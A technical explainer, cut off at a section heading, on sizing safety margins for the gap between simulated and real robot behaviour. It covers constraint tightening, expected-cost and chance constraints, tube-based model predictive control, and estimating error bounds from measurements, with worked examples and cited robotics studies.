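# Constraint Tightening and Safety Margins for the Simulation-to-Reality Gap in Robots

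## What is a safety margin against the simulation-to-reality gap?

In robot control, a safety margin is the difference between the limit a robot must meet and a stricter limit engineers use to plan its motion or train its controller. Engineers develop many controllers in simulation, where crashes do no damage and hours of practice take minutes, but a simulator's physics never matches the hardware exactly. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on hardware under the same commands. Constraint tightening means planning or training against the stricter limit to leave room for this difference.

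Suppose a wheeled robot travelling at 2 m/s must stop before it hits a wall. In simulation, it brakes at 4 m/s². Braking distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, so the simulated robot needs 0.5 m to stop. On the real floor, the tyres slip a little, which reduces the deceleration to 3.2 m/s² and increases the braking distance to 0.625 m. If the robot earns more reward the sooner it reaches the wall, the best policy in simulation drives at full speed until 0.5 m remains, then brakes and stops with the bumper at the wall. On hardware, the same policy hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

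Optimisation regularly produces this situation because, whenever reward rises towards a limit, the best policy sits on the limit, where a small error in the wrong direction violates it. An error in the other direction only leaves some space unused. If the engineers instead train the robot to stop 15 cm short of the wall, it starts to brake 0.65 m from the wall and stops 2.5 cm from it on the real floor. The error in the simulated brakes uses up 12.5 cm of the 15 cm margin.

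### Models, policies and budgets

The nominal model is the model a controller plans with, without any error term. For the braking robot it is the equation that predicts position and speed a tenth of a second ahead from a deceleration of 4 m/s². The model error, written w, is the difference between the next state the model predicts and the one the robot reaches:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

Here x is the state, u the command and f the nominal model. The model predicts a speed of 1.6 m/s after 0.1 s of braking, but the robot is still moving at 1.68 m/s, so the speed component of the error w is 0.08 m/s. An error bound is a limit on the size of w, such as "at most 0.1 m/s per step", or a set that contains w. The bound is assumed to hold either always or with a stated probability.

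The safe set contains the robot states that satisfy the safety constraint. For the braking robot, these are all the positions short of the wall. Real safe sets often combine several conditions. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk with its base at least 0.67 m above the floor, its sideways and forward tilt within fixed angles, and its centre of pressure inside the support area formed by its feet.

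How an engineer adds a safety margin depends on the type of controller. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short trajectory under constraints and executes its first step. A warehouse robot might plan its next two seconds of motion, carry out a tenth of a second, measure where it is and plan again. Because the constraints are explicit in every plan, an engineer can tighten them directly. Tube-based MPC does this by keeping a whole region around the planned trajectory, called the tube, inside the safe set. A reinforcement-learning policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into a command, and training adjusts it by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The G1's policy issues target joint positions 50 times a second. It has no explicit plan to constrain, so the margin has to be added through training or through a separate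 controller that corrects the policy's commands.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not limit harm. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a reinforcement-learning problem that adds a limit, requiring the policy to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cumulative safety cost within a cost budget, d. In a typical robot example from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the robot earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs cost for colliding with obstacles. Training looks for the policy π that maximises J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where J is the expected total reward and C the expected total cost.

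Domain randomization trains a policy across many simulators, with physical parameters that engineers draw from a range. For a small Crazyflie drone, Mestres and colleagues varied the thrust coefficient, the drag and the delay between command and response. J and C then become averages over the sampled simulators. An average can hide the simulators in which a policy fails, and the real robot's parameters may fall outside the range. Both problems help explain why As and colleagues saw such policies stay within their budget in simulation but exceed it on hardware.

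### Three places for a margin

Engineers can add a margin to a physical limit, to the cost budget, or to the cost of individual steps. A margin on a physical limit is measured in physical units, such as centimetres of clearance, degrees of joint angle or newtons of force. A margin on the budget is measured in expected cost. For example, a robot allowed an expected cost of 10 on hardware trains against a budget of 8. Budget margins can also cover errors unrelated to physics. Mestres and colleagues estimate a policy's cost from a finite number of runs and show that tightening the constraint by a bound on the estimation error makes the policy satisfy the original constraint exactly, with high probability. This margin does not cover errors in the simulator.

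An extra cost on each step leaves both the physical limit and the budget in place and charges the policy for entering situations in which the simulator is unreliable. As and colleagues replace the cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s with

c(s, a) + λυ(s, a)

Several randomized simulators start from the same state and apply the same action for one step, and υ is the sum of the variances of their predicted next states. The constant λ sets how heavily this disagreement counts. A policy that spends its time in uncertain situations uses up its budget on them and has less left for actual violations.

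The braking robot example shows that these margins are not interchangeable. Let a run cost 1 if it ends in contact with the wall and 0 otherwise, and let d be 0.05, or one contact in twenty runs. The policy that brakes at 0.5 m has a cost of 0 in simulation, where it stops just in time, but a cost of 1 on hardware, where it hits the wall every time.

A 15 cm margin on distance repairs this. Cutting the budget to 0.01, or even to 0, repairs nothing, because a simulated cost of 0 satisfies every budget and training can return the same policy. What the extra cost does depends on which simulators the engineers compare. If all of them brake at 4 m/s², they agree, the extra cost is zero and the policy again stays as it was. If half brake at 3.2 m/s² and half at 4.8 m/s², the extra cost falls on every step of hard braking, wherever on the floor the robot brakes. The policy can lower it by approaching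 more slowly, but the charge does not by itself move the stopping point away from the wall. (In the simulators with weak brakes the ordinary contact cost would do that.)

When harm builds up over a run, it is natural to tighten the budget, because no single boundary in space can express a limit on the total. Suppose a walking robot may spend ten seconds per run above a motor's rated torque, and the simulation captures only 80% of the time the real motor spends there. A simulated budget of eight seconds then corresponds to ten on hardware.

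### What "safe" means

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects definitions of constraint satisfaction, three of which matter here. Under a hard constraint, the robot stays in the safe set at every step of a run with probability 1. Under a chance constraint, the probability that a run contains any unsafe state is at most a small number δ. Under an expected-cost constraint, which CMDPs use, the expected sum of costs over a run is at most a limit d. If each unsafe step costs 1 and later steps count as much as early ones, that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps.

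Suppose we run two policies 100 times each. Policy A spends one step outside the safe set in every run, while Policy B spends 50 steps outside it in two runs and none in the other 98.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: no unsafe step, ever | breaks it | breaks it |
| Chance: at most 5% of runs contain an unsafe step | breaks it (100%) | meets it (2%) |
| Expected cost: at most 1 unsafe step per run on average | meets it (1) | meets it (1) |

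An expected-cost constraint therefore limits the average amount of violation, and the same average can come from constant small violations or rare long ones. Policy B may well be worse than policy A if the unsafe steps are light touches against a padded wall, but policy A is useless if any contact breaks the robot.

Averaging over time hides violations too. A robot that is in the safe set with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps is safe for 99% of steps on average, but it completes only about 37% of runs without a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the general point that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole run.

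Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a budget of δ expected unsafe steps per run guarantees the chance constraint at level δ. However, the budget can also exclude policies that satisfy the chance constraint. Policy B violates the safe set in only 2% of runs, but its expected number of violations is 1, so a budget of 0.05 excludes it.

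Mestres and colleagues took this approach because training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because a single yes-or-no signal per run gives the learner too little information. In the basic version of their cost function, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/N and each safe step subtracts δ/N, where N is the number of steps, and the expected total must not exceed zero. The guarantee is exact only if late steps count as much as early ones, but reinforcement learning usually discounts later steps, so late violations count for less. With δ at 0.05, 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula bounds the probability of a violation by about 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To restore the guarantee, the allowance per step, δ/N, has to shrink about thirtyfold.

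All three conditions also depend on whether the runs come from the nominal model or the hardware. A policy that meets a hard constraint in the nominal model may still violate it on hardware. To carry the constraint over, an engineer needs a bound on the model's error, and the resulting guarantee can be no stronger than that bound. If the bound always holds, a suitable margin can preserve a hard constraint. If it holds with 95% probability over a run, it can support at most a chance constraint at that level.

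### Margins set by judgement

Engineers often respond to a mismatch between simulation and reality by simply tightening a limit. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) trained two UR5e robot arms to lift an industrial component together by its handles. Grippers that pull apart or press together can tear or crush the handles, so the simulation ended an episode once the distance between the grippers had changed by more than 2 cm from its starting value. Under this limit, the force at the grippers stayed below 30 N in simulation.

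The simulator, Robosuite, leaves out the real gripper's coupler, so a policy that behaved well in simulation could squeeze too hard on hardware. Luo and colleagues considered the coupler too small to justify training from scratch. Instead, they reduced the limit from 2 cm to 1.5 cm and to 1 cm, which gives margins of 0.5 cm and 1 cm, and trained the existing policy for another 200,000 steps. The original training had taken up to 9,000 episodes of at most 200 actions each.

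On hardware they ran two kinds of policy, one that controls both arms centrally and one in which each arm acts on its own. Both lifted the component in about 24 seconds, and the team saw no squeezing or tearing. They recorded the component's height over time but report no force reading from the real grippers, so the 30 N figure comes only from simulation. They do not say how many trials they ran, report no hardware run under the original 2 cm limit for comparison, and do not derive either margin from the size of the coupler. A second safeguard smoothed the robot's commands and rejected any abrupt change between them, and it may have provided some of the protection that they credit to the margin.

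*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for robot safety into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, and warns against reading task success as direct evidence of safety. The gripper result is empirical evidence, and rather weak, because we would expect an undamaged component whether the margin was large enough or the robot never needed one.

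Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a humanoid to lift a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed into a wheelchair. Their simulated wheelchair could not move, so policies learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped the real one. The team enlarged the wheelchair's collision shape in simulation, by an amount they do not report, and on hardware the robot no longer touched the chair. In the hardware test, they replayed recorded trajectories at a third of the training speed without letting the policy react, so the result does not show how well the margin would work with the policy in control.

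Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with a coupler in *Dex-One2Many*. Their simulator did not model the coupler coming loose, so the robot hand could touch the table without harm in simulation, but the same contact detached the real hand. They prevented this without further training by adding a minimum clearance between hand and table to the low-level controller, which converts the policy's commands into joint velocities. This margin acts while the robot moves, whatever the policy commands, whereas the gripper's limit shaped the policy beforehand.

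None of these three teams derives the size of its margin from a measured model error. Their work therefore leaves open how large a margin should be for a given error and a given meaning of "safe", how much speed, reach or task success the robot loses because of the margin, and under what conditions the robot violates its real limit despite it.

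## How does tube-based predictive control turn an error bound into a margin?

An error bound limits how far the robot can miss its prediction in one step, but a plan covers many steps and the misses add up. Take a robot that moves along a line towards a wall at 1.00 m. Its next position is

x⁺ = x + u + w

where x is the current position, u the commanded move (at most 0.10 m in either direction) and w the model error (at most 0.02 m). The superscript plus marks the value one step later. If the robot carries out a fixed list of moves, it can be 0.20 m from the planned position after ten steps and a full metre from it after fifty. The example is a rescaled exercise from a textbook by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), *Model Predictive Control*, who make the general point that predictions from a fixed list of commands can spread until no plan satisfies the constraints.

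Tube-based MPC adds a feedback correction that pulls the robot back towards its plan at every step. The deviation from the plan then stays below a fixed size however long the robot runs, and that size determines the margin.

### From a one-step error to a bound on the deviation

For a linear model with any number of state variables, the real robot follows

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

The matrix A gives the effect of the current state on the next one, B gives the effect of the command, and w lies in a known set W. The controller plans with the nominal model,

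z⁺ = Az + Bv

where z is the planned state and v the planned command. The robot then executes the planned command plus a correction proportional to its deviation from the plan:

u = v + K(x − z)

The matrix K is the feedback gain. Subtracting the nominal model from the real one gives a rule for the deviation e = x − z:

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w

The planned command v cancels out, so the deviation develops in the same way whatever the robot plans to do. An engineer can therefore bound it once, before the robot moves.

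In the example, A and B are both 1, so with K = −0.5 the rule becomes e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Each step halves the old deviation and adds at most 0.02 m. If the deviation is at most 0.04 m now, it will be at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 m after the next step. A robot that starts on its plan therefore always stays within 0.04 m of it.

The interval from −0.04 to 0.04 m is an invariant set, which means that the deviation cannot leave it once inside. Formally, a set E is invariant if (A + BK)e + w is in E for every e in E and every w in W. The interval ±0.05 m is also invariant, but engineers want the smallest invariant set because its size becomes the margin. With several state variables, the smallest set is the sum of infinitely many terms, W plus (A + BK)W plus (A + BK)²W and so on, so engineers usually settle for a slightly larger set with a simpler shape. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output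 Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (Lorenzetti and Pavone, 2019) gives one efficient way to compute such a set. Even so, Rawlings and colleagues regard the construction as practical only for systems with relatively few state variables.

### Subtracting the set from the limits

The real state is z + e, so the plan is safe if z + e satisfies the limits for every e in E. If X is the set of allowed states and U the set of allowed commands, the planned states and commands must lie in

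Z = X ⊖ E and V = U ⊖ KE

The symbol ⊖ stands for the Pontryagin difference, a kind of set subtraction. X ⊖ E contains the points that stay inside X when shifted by every e in E. For a single limit h·x ≤ b, the subtraction reduces b by the largest value of h·e over E.

For the robot and the wall, this moves the planned limit from 1.00 m to 0.96 m. The command also needs a margin, because the feedback correction −0.5e can use up to 0.02 m of it. Planned moves are therefore limited to 0.08 m instead of 0.10 m, which reduces the robot's planned top speed by a fifth.

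A weaker correction requires a larger margin. With K = −0.1, nine tenths of each deviation remains at the next step, so the bound on the deviation rises to 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.20 m, and the robot must plan as if the wall stood at 0.80 m. This margin is five times as large as before, even though the physics and the error bound are unchanged.

It would seem best to correct the whole deviation at once with K = −1, which needs only 0.02 m of space and the same 0.02 m of command. That holds only while the robot measures its position exactly. If each measurement can be off by 0.01 m, the feedback also reacts to errors that are not there:

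| Gain K | Position margin, exact measurement | Command margin, exact measurement | Position margin, measurement off by up to 0.01 m | Command margin, measurement off by up to 0.01 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.20 m | 0.02 m | 0.21 m | 0.022 m |
| −0.5 | 0.04 m | 0.02 m | 0.05 m | 0.03 m |
| −1.0 | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.03 m | 0.04 m |
| −1.5 | 0.04 m | 0.06 m | 0.07 m | 0.12 m |

At K = −1.5 the robot overcorrects, and with inexact measurements the feedback alone could exceed the 0.10 m limit. Lorenzetti and Pavone address the general case, in which the robot estimates its state from noisy sensors. They find a single invariant set for the estimation and control errors together, then tighten the limits by the combined effect of both errors.

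Errors also spread from one state variable to another. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, give a numerical example with two state variables, which we can read as position and speed. The disturbance can reach 0.5 in each, and the limits are 1.85 on position, 2 on speed and 2.4 on the command. They replace the simple gain K with a more flexible correction, which an optimiser chooses to keep the tube small relative to the limits. The published correction implies margins of 0.925 on position, 1.0 on speed and about 0.88 on the command. Even with this optimised correction, the margins take up half of each state limit. The position margin is nearly twice the one-step error because a speed error now becomes a position error later.

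### Why the plan stays feasible

A controller that replans at every step also needs to find a feasible plan each time, meaning one that satisfies all the tightened limits. Each plan covers only a short time, so it can satisfy every limit and still leave the robot in a state where it can no longer avoid violating one. Suppose the earlier braking robot, which travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², plans only 0.2 s ahead. At 0.4 m from the wall it still finds a feasible plan, since full braking for 0.2 s leaves it 8 cm short of the wall. But it is then still moving at 1.2 m/s and needs another 18 cm to stop.

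The remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is a set of states where the robot could remain indefinitely by following a simple fixed rule, without breaking the tightened limits on state or command. For the braking robot, the rule is to brake fully until it stops, and the terminal set contains the states from which full braking stops it before the tightened limit. For the robot that moves in steps of up to 0.10 m, the terminal set is every position up to 0.96 m, because in the nominal model the robot stops as soon as the command is zero.

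Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, explain why this is enough when the model is exact. If the controller has a feasible plan now, then one step later it can drop the part it has just executed and add one step of the terminal rule at the end. The steps in the middle still satisfy the limits. The added step satisfies them because the old plan ended in the terminal set, and the new plan ends in that set too. A feasible plan therefore exists before the optimiser starts, and the same argument applies at every later step. Control theorists call this recursive feasibility. It depends on the limits staying where they are, and Benders and colleagues note that a moving obstacle can invalidate the leftover plan.

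Model error complicates the argument, because the robot is no longer exactly where the old plan put it. Lorenzetti and Pavone avoid this problem by starting each new plan from the previous planned state instead of the measured one. The model error then never enters the planning problem, so the argument applies unchanged, and the feedback keeps the real robot within E of the plan. However, if the errors happen to move the robot towards its goal, the new plan does not take that progress into account.

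Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust Model Predictive Control of Constrained Linear Systems with Bounded Disturbances*, let the optimiser start the plan from any state whose tube contains the measured state. If our robot measures its position as 0.50 m, the new plan may start anywhere between 0.46 m and 0.54 m. The optimiser can still continue the old plan, so the problem stays feasible from one step to the next.

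They proved that the robot converges exponentially fast to the invariant set around its target. It cannot in general converge to the target itself, because a new error occurs at every step. A robot planned to rest at 0.96 m may be anywhere between 0.92 m and 1.00 m. The proof assumes a linear model and does not extend easily to nonlinear ones.

### A tube that grows from the measured state

The fixed tube reserves 4 cm at every step of the plan, which is more than the first steps need if the robot has just measured its position. Constraints and disturbances together can leave a predictive controller without a feasible plan. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001) had already shown in *Systems with Persistent Disturbances* that suitably chosen restrictions on the constraints make the controller robust. Their tube starts at the current state and covers all the trajectories that could follow from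 it.

In the example with K = −0.5 and exact measurements, the tube starts with zero width. Each step then halves the previous half-width and adds 0.02 m:

| Steps ahead | Half-width of the tube | Planned position limit | Planned command limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 1.000 m | 0.100 m |
| 1 | 0.020 m | 0.980 m | 0.090 m |
| 2 | 0.030 m | 0.970 m | 0.085 m |
| 3 | 0.035 m | 0.965 m | 0.0825 m |
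| 4 | 0.0375 m | 0.9625 m | 0.0813 m |
| Many | 0.040 m | 0.960 m | 0.080 m |
| Fixed tube, every step | 0.040 m | 0.960 m | 0.080 m |

The first command can use the full 0.10 m. The plan can also place the robot's next position at 0.98 m, so that it arrives between 0.96 m and 1.00 m, as long as the rest of the plan takes it back to 0.96 m. With K = −0.1, the tube's final width is much larger and the tube approaches it more slowly. The width is 0.02 m after one step, 0.038 m after two and 0.13 m after ten. A growing tube therefore matters most when the feedback is weak and the plan is short.

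Rawlings and colleagues consider this approach harder to implement than a single tube around one nominal plan, because each measured state lies off the old plan and recursive feasibility no longer follows directly. In the example, the table's schedule of limits restores it. Suppose the old plan put the robot at 0.97 m two steps ahead, exactly on the limit, and by the next measurement an error has pushed the robot 2 cm closer to the wall. Feedback removes half of that error over the following step, so the shifted plan reaches 0.98 m. That position is now only one step ahead, where the limit is 0.98 m, so the shifted plan still fits. The same holds at every step, because the limit relaxes by exactly as much as the error can still have moved the robot. The terminal set must leave room for any error that remains at the end of the plan.

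### Nonlinear robots and the contraction rate

A robot arm is not linear. The effect of a torque depends on the arm's posture and speed, so A and B change along the motion and there is no single matrix A + BK from which to compute an invariant set. However, we can often still find a measure of distance for which, if two copies of the nominal robot receive the same planned commands plus feedback, each step multiplies the distance between them by at most ρ. This factor, called the contraction rate, lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 in the linear example.

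Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, use the contraction rate to describe the whole tube with one number per step. If w̄ bounds the one-step model error in the chosen distance, the size of the tube k steps ahead is

sₖ = w̄(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)

With w̄ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5, the formula reproduces the half-widths in the table above. A general limit g(z, v) ≤ 0 on states and commands becomes

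g(z, v) + c·sₖ ≤ 0

where c is the most that g can change per unit of distance. For the wall in the example c is 1, and for the command limit it is 0.5. The engineer computes ρ, w̄ and each c in advance, so the controller only has to add a known number to each limit while it plans. In exchange, the tube has a fixed shape and can only change in size, so it may claim space in directions where the robot hardly deviates.

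The terminal set must be chosen carefully, because an arm can come to rest in many postures and the best one depends on where the user wants its hand. Nubert and colleagues let the optimiser choose the resting posture together with the plan. In that posture, the tube must fit inside every limit even at its full long-run size, w̄/(1 − ρ). If the user asks for a point inside an obstacle, the optimiser chooses a resting posture that the arm can reach safely, with the hand close to that point.

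### Tests on a real arm

Nubert and colleagues tested this design on a real KUKA LBR4+ arm. They controlled the four joints that determine the position of its hand and limited joint speed to 2.3 rad/s and joint acceleration to 8 rad/s². The nominal model assumes that each joint accelerates exactly as commanded, but the low-level controllers produce that acceleration imperfectly, which causes the model error. The largest error they measured in any component of the state over one 0.4 s planning step was 0.06, and they designed for 0.1 as a precaution. Since the tube grows in proportion to the error bound, this made every margin two thirds larger than the measured maximum required.

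The controller replanned every 0.4 s, while the feedback corrected the motion 1,000 times a second. In thousands of runs with different starting states and targets, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle. Nubert and colleagues attribute this to the error bound and call the result safe but conservative. They report no runs without the margin, so we don't know how many collisions it prevented, if any. The runs suggest that the margin was larger than the arm needed for the errors that occurred.

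Solving the planning problem was slow, so the arm took 0.4 to 0.8 s to respond to a new target. The team trained a neural network to imitate the controller, using about 50 million examples of its decisions. The network computed a command in 1 ms, about 200 times faster than the original controller, and could issue a new one every 40 ms. To keep this version simple, the team included only the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself.

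A network never imitates a controller perfectly, and the team covered the difference with the same kind of margin. They treated the effect of a slightly wrong command as one more source of model error and split the total bound into two parts:

w̄ = w̄(model) + w̄(network)

If the network's command changes the next state by no more than the second part, the original guarantee still holds. In simulation, the network met this condition at about 90% of the sampled points. Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few for a high-probability guarantee over whole trajectories.

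They report no failures in their hardware runs, but the arm sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to a large feedback gain combined with noisy measurements. The gain table above shows the same effect, where a measurement error of 0.01 m doubles the command margin at K = −1. The arm's acceleration margin did not account for measurement noise, and they suggest either including the noise in the design or using a smaller feedback gain.

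### An error bound that depends on the motion

Errors measured on the KUKA arm were also larger at higher commanded accelerations. A constant bound must cover the error at the highest acceleration the robot can command, so it overstates the error when the robot moves gently. The overestimate matters most near obstacles, where a robot has good reason to slow down.

We can add this to the robot and the wall. Suppose the model error is at most 0.01 m plus a tenth of the commanded move. At the maximum command of 0.10 m this gives 0.02 m, as before, but a stationary robot has an error of only 0.01 m. The tube then follows

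s⁺ = 0.55s + 0.1|v| + 0.01

The factor is 0.55 instead of 0.5 because the feedback can make the real move larger than the planned one, which adds a little error. While the robot plans moves of 0.08 m, the half-width settles at 0.04 m, the same as for the fixed tube. Once the plan has the robot stop, the half-width shrinks to 0.032 m after one step, 0.028 m after two, and eventually 0.022 m. Because the optimiser accounts for the smaller margin that slower motion needs, the robot can plan to rest at about 0.978 m instead of 0.96 m.

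*Dynamic Tube MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2019) also lets the optimiser choose the strength of the feedback. The paper simulates a vehicle flying between five obstacles under a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s². The width of the tube follows a simple equation, in which faster feedback makes the tube narrower. If we leave out the uncertainty about air drag, the paper's settings imply that the position error settles at no more than 0.6 m with the slowest feedback allowed and 0.075 m with the fastest. Fast feedback reacts aggressively to measurement noise, so the optimisation penalises it. The resulting plans use fast feedback in narrow gaps and slow feedback in the open. In 1,000 simulated runs with random disturbances, the vehicle stayed inside the tube.

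In another simulation, they held the strength of the feedback constant and made the drag uncertain instead. The resulting error grows with the square of the speed, and their bound on it rises from 0.2 m/s² at 1 m/s to 1.25 m/s² at the top speed of 2.5 m/s. The planned trajectory slowed down near obstacles, which narrowed the tube, and sped up again in open space. With a constant bound instead, the tube became so wide that the optimiser found no feasible plan from the same initial guess.

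*State-Dependent Dynamic Tube MPC* (Surma and Jamshidnejad, 2023) reaches a similar result for simulated search-and-rescue robots, whose disturbances depend on where they are. The paper's tube always lies inside the fixed one, and its controller finds feasible plans in more cases. However, the controller must compute the set of possible deviations for each step while the robot is running, whereas a fixed set can be computed in advance.

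### A robust planner for industrial arms

*Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (Wullt, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) combines a tube of adjustable size with an error bound that depends on both speed and acceleration. Industrial operators commonly keep an arm slow enough that model errors do not push it off its collision-free path. Wullt and colleagues wanted a controller that slows the arm only where the errors require it.

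The controller first uses the nominal model to compute the torques that should produce a desired acceleration. If the model were exact, each joint would then behave like a simple mass that accelerates on command. Because the masses and the damping are uncertain, some error remains, and Wullt and colleagues bound it by

β = a × acceleration + b × speed + c

Here the acceleration and the speed are the overall sizes of the joint accelerations and joint speeds. The constants a and b cover errors in the mass and in the speed-dependent forces, while c covers whatever remains at rest, such as an error in the gravity term. The size of the tube, δ, grows according to

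δ⁺ = (ρ + L)δ + β

L plays the same role as the extra 0.05 in the wall example. It allows for the real arm moving faster or accelerating harder than planned. The method requires ρ + L to be less than 1, because otherwise the tube grows without limit and the guarantee is lost. If the model is too uncertain, L is too large to meet this requirement. When the arm is at rest, the tube settles at c/(1 − ρ − L). The size of a fixed tube must instead be the worst error over all motions, divided by 1 − ρ.

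To avoid obstacles, the controller finds a collision-free path in the space of joint angles and covers it with overlapping balls that contain only collision-free postures. It shrinks each ball's radius by an amount proportional to δ, and the planned posture must stay inside one of the smaller balls at every step. Every plan must also end at rest, with room for the tube. These conditions produce a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Wullt and colleagues prove that if the bound holds and the balls connect the start to the goal, the controller always has a feasible plan, the arm never collides, and it comes to rest near the goal.

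They tested the design in simulation on a six-joint ABB IRB 1100 arm that picked an object from a bin and placed it on a shelf. They varied the uncertainty in the link masses and the damping, with three runs at each level. They compared four controllers: one with the adjustable tube, one with a fixed tube, one with no margin, and one with no margin but a perfect model. The arm never collided with anything, but the controller with no margin and an imperfect model ran out of feasible plans in every run, so the arm got stuck.

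At low uncertainty, the fixed and adjustable tubes were about equally fast. As uncertainty rose, the fixed tube took up too much of the available space, while the adjustable tube still worked at more than three times that level. The arm with the adjustable tube took longer to reach the goal, because a larger error bound forces slower motion. Planning took about twice as long as it did without a margin, but at most 33 ms, within the 40 ms available.

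A further experiment used error data from a real seven-joint Franka arm, but the test runs were again simulated. Wullt and colleagues fitted the constants a, b and c to a public set of measurements and raised c until the bound covered about 95% of them. They then simulated ten random corridors, with errors drawn from a distribution fitted to the same data. With the adjustable tube, the arm completed all ten safely in an average of 9.04 s. With a perfect model and no margin, it took 2.17 s, a lower limit that no real controller is likely to reach. The fixed-tube controller needed so much room that it could not run at all, and the controller without a margin again got stuck.

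The experiment shows that the adjustable tube can still work with errors of a realistic size, though at about a quarter of the ideal speed. It is weaker evidence of safety on a real arm, because ten safe runs with simulated errors do not make up for two gaps in the error bound. The proof assumes a bound that always holds, but this one missed about 5% of the measured errors. It also leaves out errors in the joint positions, which the team attributes mainly to measurement noise.

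### Learning the size of the tube

A contraction rate is hard to derive for a legged robot because the robot's motion changes abruptly each time a foot lands. *Dynamic Tube MPC* (2024), which shares its name with the method of Lopez and colleagues, describes how to learn the size of the tube from simulation instead. The planner uses a model with fewer state variables than the robot, for example only its position, and a separate tracking controller makes the full robot follow the plan. A second model, trained on many parallel simulations, predicts how far the robot will stray from the plan in the coming steps, given its recent history. The planner then adjusts the plan so that a tube of the predicted size stays clear of obstacles.

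The engineers deployed the method on ARCHER, a 3D hopping robot, where it steered the robot safely through cluttered spaces. On some of their test problems, a tube of fixed size either left no feasible plan or made the robot highly conservative. Unlike the tubes derived from a contraction rate, a learned tube is only as reliable as its predictions. Its training data come from simulation, so they mainly capture the difference between the simple planning model and the simulated robot. The tube covers the remaining difference between the simulator and the hardware only if the simulations include errors at least as large as those of the real robot.

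## How is a margin sized from measured model error?

The tube calculations start from an error bound, which an engineer can obtain by measurement. The engineer brings the robot to a state x, sends a command u, records the state the robot reaches and subtracts the state the nominal model predicts. The difference is one sample of the model error w. The engineer repeats this for many states and commands, then uses the samples to choose a bound that new errors are unlikely to exceed.

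A robot usually has more state variables than its model. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) modelled a four-legged robot as a unicycle, whose state is two position coordinates and a heading. They read these three values from the robot and ignored the state of its legs. The robot's walking controller turned each commanded speed and turning rate into joint motion, so any inaccuracy in that controller also counts as model error.

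### One-step and multi-step errors

The size of the error depends on how long the engineer waits before comparing. The quadruped's walking controller runs 1,000 times a second, but the unicycle model advances in 0.1 s steps, so each measured error builds up over 100 control steps.

The robot in the earlier example moves along a line with an error of at most 0.02 m per step. Without feedback, ten worst-case errors in the same direction add up to 0.20 m. If the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.02 m and 0.02 m, they tend to cancel, and the ten-step error stays within about 0.09 m in 99% of runs. If a worn tyre makes the robot overshoot by 0.02 m at every step, the ten-step error reaches the full 0.20 m. Both cases have the same one-step bound, so distinguishing them requires measuring the error over several steps.

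A nonlinear model can also amplify early errors. The earlier formula for the tube's size still applies, but with a growth factor above 1 in place of the contraction rate ρ. With a factor of 1.1, the ten-step bound is 0.32 m instead of 0.20 m. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a neural-network model of a heated building in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*. They used the model to predict many steps ahead and compared each prediction with the recorded temperatures, which avoided the need for the formula.

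Multi-step errors have the drawback of depending on the feedback used during the recording. With a gain of K = −0.5, feedback keeps the robot in the example within 0.04 m of its plan however long it runs. A ten-step bound of 0.20 m from a recording without feedback would therefore make the margin five times too large. One-step errors carry over to a new gain more easily, because the tube calculation accounts for the feedback separately.

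### How many measurements are enough

The simplest bound is the largest error in the list. Its coverage is the probability that a new error falls within it. Suppose the engineer wants a coverage of at least 1 − ε, and let t be the size that new errors exceed with probability ε. The largest measured error is smaller than t only if all N measured errors are. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The bound therefore has the required coverage with a confidence of at least

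1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

For 95% confidence, N must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), which is roughly 3/ε:

| Coverage of a new error | Measurements for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Coverage is the probability that the next error falls within the bound. Confidence is the probability that a set of measurements yields a bound with at least the stated coverage. About one in twenty sets of 99 measurements contains none of the largest 3% of errors, so its bound covers less than 97% of errors.

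The rule works for any distribution of errors, as long as the measurements are independent and new errors come from the same distribution. However, successive errors in one run are rarely independent. A robot that spends a minute on a patch of wet floor may record 600 errors that reveal little about the dry floor next to it.

### A test on two robots

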